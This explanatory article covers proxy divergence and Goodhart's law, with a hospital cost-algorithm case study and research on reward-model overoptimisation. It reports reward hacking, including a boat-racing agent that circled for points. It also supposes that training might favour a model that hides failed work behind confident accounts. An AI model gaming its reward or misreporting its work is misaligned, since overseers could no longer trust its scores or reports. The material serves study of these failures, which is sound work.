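# Silent proxy divergence: AI systems that score well on an indicator while missing its purpose

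## What a proxy is, and when its failure is silent

Silent proxy divergence occurs when a system that people manage using numbers keeps scoring better on an indicator, but the outcome the indicator was meant to track stops improving or gets worse, and none of the system's routinely reported figures show this. The problem is older than artificial intelligence, and schools, central banks and colonial governments have all had versions of it. It matters for AI because almost every AI system learns from some kind of indicator, and automated training can search for high scores far more thoroughly than a person trying to meet a target.

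Suppose a primary school wants its pupils to read well, meaning that a child can follow an unfamiliar book and tell somebody what happened in it. That is the goal, what people want the system to achieve in the world. Nobody can check it directly for three hundred children every term, so the school sets a forty-minute multiple-choice test and tracks the average mark. The mark is the proxy, a measurable indicator that people optimise or monitor in place of the goal.

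John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that it is often very difficult or impossible to skip the proxy and work on the goal itself, which for the school is reading. Many goals are too costly or too vague to observe. No one can design an indicator that anticipates every circumstance in which it will have to stand for the goal. Choosing consistently between options also requires ranking them, which pushes towards a single number even when the goal has many sides.

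Optimisation pressure is how hard people, or a training process, push for a high proxy score. There is hardly any if the head teacher just reads the marks and files them, but a lot if the marks decide teachers' pay. The effect of the pressure depends on the available ways to raise a mark. Teaching vocabulary improves both the mark and the children's reading. Reading novels aloud for pleasure may improve their reading but barely affect the mark, while drilling them to cross out the two least plausible answers improves only the mark. John and colleagues expect that, even if nobody cheats, more time will go to activities like the drill because they often take less effort, and this will leave less time for other activities, perhaps including the novels.

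Proxy divergence is the state in which further gains on the proxy bring no gain, or a loss, on the goal, even if earlier gains came with progress on both. In the first year of testing, for example, pupils' marks and reading may well improve together, and divergence begins only when further marks come from test technique. Pressure to raise the proxy does not always cause divergence. John and colleagues point out that some proxies have a direct causal tie to the goal and are hard to fake, and that outside pressure on whoever runs the system can limit the gap between proxy and goal, as when parents move their children to another school.

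The divergence is silent if none of the figures the school routinely reports would reveal it. The average mark rises, more children pass, and the teachers' grades agree with the test because the teachers base them on practice papers. This agreement is weak evidence that the school is meeting its goal, because all these figures share the same error. The school needs an outside measure, which is evidence about the goal that nobody has optimised and whose errors do not depend on the proxy. For example, a visitor could give twenty randomly chosen children a book they have never seen and ask them about it. With only twenty children the result would be rough, but skill at crossing out silly answers would not affect it.

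### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, while at the Bank of England, that a statistical pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, called this a "jocular footnote", but it came out of a real embarrassment for the Bank. The Bank had found a stable relation between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates, and had used it to argue for lifting direct controls on credit. Within a couple of years the relation broke down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, though it held for a narrower one. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing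 of British universities. The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law for social statistics, that the more weight an indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first, and independently.

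These three claims differ slightly. Goodhart's concerns a correlation that stops holding. Campbell's adds harm to what the number is meant to track, as when a test makes the teaching worse. Strathern's is the most quotable and the most sweeping, since it omits the "tend to" in Goodhart's 1975 wording. Yet a reading test that a school takes somewhat seriously may remain a decent measure of reading for years.

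### How training pushes on a proxy

In AI, a training procedure pushes the proxy up. Suppose the school buys a tutoring program that picks each child's next exercise, and the vendor trains it by reinforcement learning. In this method, a system, usually called an agent, tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what follows. The procedure then adjusts the system so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. For the tutoring program, the reward might be the child's mark on the next test. A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its outputs. The tutoring program's policy determines which exercise to offer each child, and a language model's policy is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Training moves the policy step by step towards higher average reward, and the goal enters the calculation only through the reward.

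Helpfulness is harder to compute than a test mark, because nobody knows how to write a formula for it. Developers therefore often train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. They show raters pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and fit the reward model so that preferred responses get higher scores. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is usually 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Developers then train the language model to get higher scores, using many more responses than the raters compared. The scores are a proxy for raters' preferences, which are themselves a proxy for helpfulness.

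Researchers also need to know how far training has moved a policy from its starting point, and for this they use the KL distance. (Its standard name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence; "distance" keeps it apart from proxy divergence, though it is not a distance in the strict sense, because swapping the two policies changes the result.) To compute it, one draws responses from the trained policy, takes for each the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the original one, and averages:

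KL = average of ln [ π(y) / π₀(y) ], over responses y drawn from π

Here π is the trained policy and π₀ the original. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Suppose a model initially answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. If it answers "yes" 90% of the time after training, it has moved 0.37 nats. If it always answers "yes", it has moved 0.69. The number measures only how much the answers have changed, not whether they have improved. It is also a rough measure of optimisation pressure, and developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy's responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

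### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which putting pressure on a proxy can spoil it. The paper treats the goal and the proxy as two functions that each assign a number to every possible state of a system. In the basic set-up, whoever is in charge accepts only states whose proxy value exceeds some threshold. A higher threshold means more pressure.

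**Regressional.** An imperfect proxy contains noise, and selecting for a high score selects for the noise as well. Say that a child's mark is the sum of reading ability and luck, where luck covers guesses, a good night's sleep and a passage that happened to be about the child's favourite animal. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and let them be independent and follow the bell curve. A child scores 3. Ability and luck enter this sum in exactly the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it, and the child's expected ability is 1.5. More generally, the expected goal value is the score multiplied by

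variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of noise)

If luck had a variance of 4, the same score of 3 would point to an ability of only 0.6. The figure of 1.5 holds because ability and luck follow the same bell curve. It would also hold for any other distribution they shared, but equal means and variances alone would not guarantee it.

If the school uses the test to pick the best reader out of ten children, the top scorer will have a mark of about 2.2 and an ability of about 1.1 on average. Out of a thousand children, the averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3. Choosing from the larger group roughly doubles both the child's ability and the gap between mark and ability. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, and they are right about the gap. But each extra mark still brings half a unit of reading ability, so this is not yet proxy divergence in the sense used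 above. For the gains in ability to stop, the noise must produce extreme values far more often than a bell curve does, or another mechanism must be at work.

**Extremal.** Selection can push a system into states unlike those where people observed the link between proxy and goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit, so the usual relation between measured speed and storm damage no longer applies. The same can happen with an accurate instrument and a simplified formula, if the omitted terms are small in ordinary conditions and large in extreme ones. It can also happen with a reward model that has to score responses unlike any the raters compared.

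In a **causal** failure, intervening breaks the link between the proxy and its purpose. If a head teacher rewrites the marks on a reading test, the average goes up but nobody reads any better. This can also happen to someone who fully understands the system. Wind speed is a good guide to where a windmill will be profitable, but enough windmills in one place slow the wind.

A proxy may fail adversarially, when other people act on it to serve their own aims. John and colleagues retell how French officials in Hanoi, fearing plague in 1902, paid a bounty for rats and later for rat tails alone. People handed in thousands of tails, but tailless rats began to appear in the streets and some residents started breeding rats. When the programme ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

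*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who trains a prediction formula on honest data and publishes it. The people it will judge, who might be loan applicants, then alter their data, at some cost, to get a better prediction. In the simplest version, everyone shifts each item in proportion to its weight in the formula, and every prediction is too high by the same amount, which is the sum of the squared weights divided by a cost parameter. A statistician who knows that parameter can subtract the error in advance. So gaming does not always ruin a proxy, although the cost of gaming is seldom known so exactly outside a model.

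Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four kinds often occur together, and the boundaries between them depend on who acts. If a teacher rewrites the marks behind the head's back, the causal case becomes an adversarial one. An AI system in training need not be an adversary in this sense. Training keeps whatever scores well, so a policy can end up in an extreme or self-defeating region without having any aim that conflicts with its developers' aims.

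### The boat that went in circles

Some proxy failures are hard to miss. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would understand the goal as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it, but the researchers assumed the score would reflect the racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet averaged 20 percent more points than human players.

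This is specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal wording of an objective in a way its designer did not intend. When the objective is a training reward, researchers also call it reward hacking. DeepMind (2020) explained that the reward for hitting targets had made going in circles the optimal policy, so the agent's behavior was not a failure of learning.

Anyone who watches a few seconds of the game can see that something has gone wrong. But OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing ability, and by score alone the burning boat would have looked like a better driver than any ordinary human. The failure was visible because somebody watched the game and because finishing a race is a goal that a person can check at a glance.

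Suppose the tutoring program's training has settled on answer-elimination drills because they raise the next mark faster than long passages do. The vendor's dashboard shows marks rising, more children passing, more minutes of practice and no software errors. These figures are all accurate, but none of them measures how well a child can read a novel two years later, which is where the loss would appear. Studying the dashboard more closely may not help, because in some settings provably no amount of proxy data can reveal the gap between the proxy and its purpose.

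Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on both the system and the people who monitor it. The visitor with the unfamiliar book could expose the failure in an afternoon. If the school then made the visitor's findings a target and the vendor trained on them, the findings would no longer be an outside measure, and the school would need another.

### Malfunctions, changed data and deception

Proxy divergence can occur even when every part of a system works as specified. In an ordinary malfunction, such as the scanner misreading answer sheets, some part does not, and repairing it restores the old behaviour. A malfunction can lead to proxy divergence if it happens to raise the score. If the scanner counts double-marked answers as correct, a training process that rewards high scores may lead the tutoring program to encourage double-marking. The bug, which once added only a little noise, would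 then become the main source of further gains.

A change in the input data can also make a proxy diverge from its goal, even when nobody is optimising the proxy. For example, if a new intake of pupils speaks another language at home, the old test may track their reading less well. Engineers can often detect such a shift by comparing new inputs with old ones, whereas divergence under optimisation can develop while the pupils and the test stay the same. The two causes can overlap, however. John and colleagues argue that random change in a complex environment already tends to weaken the link between proxy and goal, and that optimisation goes further by steering the system towards environments where the link is weak. The bounty in Hanoi did this by leading people to farm rats.

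Deception requires more than either, because the system must produce outputs for the false belief they will give somebody. The tutoring program's dashboard misleads the school, but nothing in the program selects the figures to mislead, and the figures are true, so an investigator looking for lies will find none. Proxy divergence and deception can overlap when the reward depends on what an overseer believes. If raters score a system's account of its own work, and a confident account of failed work scores higher than an honest one, training favours concealment just as it favoured the drills. Plain proxy divergence may then become a policy that hides its failures, and the raters could not tell from the scores alone when the change happened.

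## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

A widely used hospital algorithm produced proxy divergence without gaming or deception. Many US health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to help decide who gets them. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these products.

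Ideally, a hospital would offer places in the programme to the patients who would gain most from it. That would require estimating how each patient's next year would go with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest health needs will gain most, and try to find those patients. The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race, to produce a risk score for the following year. Its label, the quantity it was trained to predict, was the patient's total medical spending in that following year.

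Spending seemed a sensible proxy for illness because sicker people usually receive more care, and insurers already record what it costs. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer called cost a very efficient summary of a person's health care needs that requires no data cleaning. The programmes also aim partly to save money, so patients with high future costs are an obvious target. The choice was also standard. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

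The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment in the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctors whether the programme would help, and gave the doctors information from the patients' records.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers compared each patient's score with the patient's actual health in the year the score was meant to forecast. If the score captured need equally well in both groups, Black and White patients with the same score would be about equally ill on average:

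E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

Here H is a measure of health, R is the risk score and E is the average. Statisticians call this property calibration across groups.

At the same risk score, Black patients were on average sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 among White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their HbA1c, a marker of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier research on diabetes to calculate that a gap of this size implies a 30% difference in mortality from all causes.

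They then ran a simulation to measure how the gap affected who got places on the programme. They compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

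The 46.5% measures the gap and is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would do. The simulation used each patient's actual health, which no algorithm can know in advance. It also replaced White patients only with Black ones, never with other White patients who were sicker than their scores implied. When the researchers trained an algorithm to predict illness, 26.7% of the patients in its top group were Black.

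### A check that the score passed

The score predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients' costs over the next year averaged $5,147 and White patients' averaged $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A hospital that compared predictions with actual costs separately for each group would have found little wrong.

Counting the patients above the top threshold would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of that group, so the count could have suggested that the score favoured them. Only data on illness could show that their share should have been even larger. Across the whole sample, Black patients averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.2.

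The score could predict cost accurately and still misjudge illness because spending reflects the care patients receive, which can be less than they need. Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and still $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific illnesses. So if a Black patient and a White patient have the same expected spending, the Black patient is usually sicker. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will give them the same score, so making it more accurate would not close the gap.

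All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including problems with transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

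A model is accurate on the proxy when its predictions match the recorded label, here next year's bills. The label is valid for the goal if it puts patients in the order the goal requires, here by how ill they are. More data and better fitting can improve accuracy without changing validity. In October 2019 New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the company replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That was true, but it addressed accuracy, and the regulators were concerned about validity.

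The researchers could see the gap because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the training label and the patients' health records. Outside auditors rarely get such data, since companies usually keep these algorithms private. The inputs included earlier diagnoses, but the algorithm was trained to predict only spending, not later illness or laboratory results.

Health records are still an imperfect check on the score, because a patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this with a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. Compared with a label that also used blood tests, the model underestimated risk in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Such missed diagnoses would make Black patients in the hospital study look healthier than they were, so the true gap may well be larger than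 reported.

### Changing the label

The score diverged from illness because the developers had chosen cost as the label before training began. Patients did not run up bills to get a place, and the algorithm did not exploit a loophole, so the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law does not apply.

To test how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, leaving out race and changing only the label. The first algorithm predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. The researchers then looked at the top 3% of patients by each algorithm's score, using the one-third of the data they had kept out of training.

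| Label used in training | Top group's share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three algorithms predict every outcome reasonably well, and a developer could defend any of them. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The algorithm trained on total costs is the best of the three at finding expensive patients but the worst at finding chronic illness.

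The researchers contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index combining health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped this first experiment would lead to changes in a later version of the product.

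Adding data can make a model worse at its purpose when the model is trained on a poor label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it also enrolled more Black patients. Past spending is a good predictor of future spending, but it also reflects past differences in access to care. If the extra inputs improved the cost predictions, as one would expect, they did so while making the model worse at finding sick patients.

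### Objections to the study

Optum, UnitedHealth's business services arm, called the researchers' conclusions misleading. It told Healthcare Finance News that the cost model was only one of many data elements intended for selecting patients. The researchers had already tested part of this defence, because doctors at the hospital could use their own judgement about most referrals. The doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Selecting those with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9%.

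The company's other point, that a cost model ought to predict cost, has some force if the programme exists to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that future cost is a reasonable label for that purpose, but they note that these programmes do not lower costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, while spending on primary care and home help goes up. Even a hospital that cares only about money therefore has a reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs.

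Illness is an imperfect label too, because an algorithm that ranked patients perfectly by illness could still give places to people whom extra nursing cannot help. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, but the study did not test this.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer replicated the findings nationally, which largely addresses this concern about the algorithm itself, but not about how doctors elsewhere respond to its scores.

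Enrolment in the programme may also change the relation between cost and illness. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalysed the released data, splitting patients into high and low groups on both cost and number of chronic conditions. Of all patients with a high number of conditions, 38% were in the low-cost group, compared with only 13% of such patients who were enrolled, perhaps because closer supervision leads to more treatment and higher costs. The cause is uncertain because only 452 of the 48,784 records belonged to enrolled patients, and the hospital had not chosen them at random. The main finding about race probably still holds, because Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether the programme's effects differed by race and found no difference.

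### Later audits and rules

*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes bias from mismeasured proxies as harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) draws on work with dozens of organisations and reports biased algorithms throughout the US healthcare system. Their advice, which *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes, is to focus on what an algorithm predicts and not on the variables it uses. The comparison of the 150-input and 128-input models suggests, however, that the choice of inputs also matters when a better label is unavailable.

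An audit may not need much data. In 2025 *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used a method called AEquity to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, was enough to identify the least biased one. The method still needs records of the alternatives. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, from 2026, argues that a conventional validity test would have accepted cost as a measure. That is true of tests that compare cost with other records of how much care people use, but Obermeyer and colleagues also ran a validity test that compared the score with illness, separately by race, and the score failed.

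A 2024 US federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Healthcare providers had until May 2025 to comply, and must make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools. The American College of Radiology reported at the time that the government's enforcement plans had become less clear. A court later struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions, but a June 2026 Federal Register notice confirmed that the rest remains in force.

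In July 2026 the US health department (HHS) ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. That liability had covered practices with unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. The department will now consider statistical disparities only as evidence of intentional discrimination. An algorithm that excludes race and predicts cost can produce a large disparity without anyone intending it, so the change removes one legal route for challenging a badly chosen prediction target.

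Disclosure rules have also loosened. From January 2025, certified health record software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its intended use, training data, validation and performance (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a final rule of October 2026 eliminates these "model cards". A careful reader could have spotted the mismatch from a card that gave complex health needs as the intended use and future spending as the test of accuracy. The performance figures alone would not have revealed it, because a model that predicts spending well scores highly on that test.

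## Reward models: measuring the point where a higher score stops helping

The hospital's risk score was a poor guide to illness from the day its developers chose cost as the label, and nobody was trying to raise the score. When a language model is trained with a reward model, it keeps shifting towards the responses that score highest, and the gap between score and quality can grow as it does. To measure that growth, researchers need to know the true quality of responses at many stages of training, and having people judge that many is expensive.

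Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement by using a model in place of people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this gold model to compare the responses in 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They reproduce the gold model's comparisons imperfectly, much as an ordinary reward model reproduces people's.

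The researchers then optimized against the proxies in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the language model unchanged, but the kept responses differ from its usual ones by a KL distance of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. The second was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model in many small steps.

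Under both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Overoptimisation is the range in which the two move in opposite directions. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the response with the top proxy score was "A sponge", the correct answer. With n = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, and the proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold reward had fallen from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, however, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

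Developers see the same pattern in practice. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of an online course on training with human feedback, describes runs in which the training reward keeps climbing while separate evaluations of the model peak and then decline. Someone who watched only the training reward would think the run was healthy and have no reason to stop it.

### Where the two curves peak

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the average gold reward well. Let d be the square root of the KL distance, and let R be the gain in gold reward over the original language model. Then

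best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The numbers a and b come from fitting the curve to the data. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly further pressure reduces the gain. Both differ between the two methods and between proxies.

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak lies at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. The peak therefore lies at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its height is b times that distance.

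Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. I chose these round numbers to simplify the arithmetic, and they don't come from the experiments. The table also assumes that the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. Real proxy scores follow a slightly curved line, which Gao and colleagues could not fit well.

| n | KL distance (nats) | d | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
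| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The gold reward peaks at 1.00 when n is about 147. By n = 60,000 it has fallen by a third, while the proxy score has risen another 58%. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a developer who overshoots slightly loses little. The loss becomes serious as n grows, and at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt, the entire gain is gone.

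With reinforcement learning, the gain falls more slowly after its peak. It returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats and returns to zero at about 55 nats. The formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried fitted worse or needed an extra parameter.

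The best-of-n formula also correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, though the researchers had seen results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, when they chose it.

But KL distance is a poor way to compare pressure between methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further in KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically go about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective started to fall. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the largest reward gain possible at each KL distance and found that best-of-n came close to that limit, while three common training methods were well below it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL distance, their two methods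 looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before the gold reward fell. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies barely beat chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference, but using 8,000 distinct comparisons improved the results. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter model started better than a 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this finding rests on only two sizes. It also cites work in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion one when both were trained directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model.

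### Why ordinary noise cannot explain the fall

In the school example, the expected ability behind a mark was a fixed fraction of the mark. The same holds for the expected gold reward behind a proxy score that equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a higher score therefore always raises the expected gold reward, but by less than it raises the score. Gao and colleagues prove this for a gold reward and noise that both follow bell curves, and show that it holds approximately if the noise instead stays within a narrow range.

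The measured gold reward did eventually fall, so either the noise was of another kind or another mechanism was at work. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that noise with occasional enormous errors can cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to the extremal mechanism, in which selection leads to responses unlike those in the training comparisons. For instance, if longer answers were always better in those comparisons, the proxy will learn to reward length and keep doing so after answers have become too long. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

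On this reading, noise keeps a below the slope of the proxy score, and b reflects how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar responses. If larger models generalise better, this would also explain why b shrinks as proxies get larger.

### What a KL penalty does

Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL distance from the reward, which is called a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues tried several sizes of penalty and found that none changed the gold reward at a given KL distance. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, so it acted like stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at any given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy score and the gold reward. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

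If this holds generally, a penalty helps someone who knows roughly where the peak is, but it does not raise the peak. A developer without a gold reward has to guess how strong to make the penalty.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show mathematically why a weak penalty is dangerous. If λ is the weight on the KL distance, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(score/λ), then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. If the proxy overrates a response by one point, that response gets e^(1/λ) times too much weight relative to a correctly scored one, which is 2.7 times for λ = 1 and 148 times for λ = 0.2. The loss of gold reward can therefore grow exponentially as the proxy's errors get larger or the penalty gets weaker.

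### How much data a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K the KL budget, meaning the largest KL distance that the developer allows. The best achievable gain in gold reward then grows roughly in proportion to

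√min(ln M, K)

so whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

In the proof, there is a huge stock of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. When N is large, the best of N draws from the bell curve is on average about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. A budget of K nats allows about as much selection as picking the best of e^K draws, so K limits the gain to at most σ√(2K).

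The limit from M comes from counting. A set of M comparisons mentions at most 2M different responses and contains no information about any others, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average. Only about 2pM of the mentioned responses are relevant to a given prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. Together the two arguments give

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

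The second half of the proof gives a procedure that gets near this ceiling. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses about M comparisons and ranks the responses completely. For each prompt, it then draws about e^K of the relevant ranked responses at random and chooses the highest. The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so for large budgets the procedure comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. If the comparisons are noisy, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win works almost as well once there are enough comparisons.

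Once the KL distance K passes about ln(pM), increasing it further cannot raise the maximum possible gain, and with an imperfect proxy it risks overoptimisation. Doubling this safe limit requires squaring pM. If every response is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), 1,000 comparisons support about 7 nats, a million support 14, and a trillion support 28. Each doubling raises the possible gain by only 41%, because the gain grows with the square root of the limit.

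The theorem describes the best possible use of the data. Its proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each response at the average gold reward implied by the data. With that proxy, the gold reward levels off but never falls, but this is not guaranteed for a trained reward model.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts from a public set of real user questions. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. They repeated the test with a method that reweights the same responses to imitate ideal reinforcement learning.

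For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, while a line in √M explained 80% and a line in M explained 57%. For the larger proxies, the line in √(ln M) explained between 97% and 99%. When the researchers added realistic noise, which flipped a third of the labels, the fits fell to about 95–96%.

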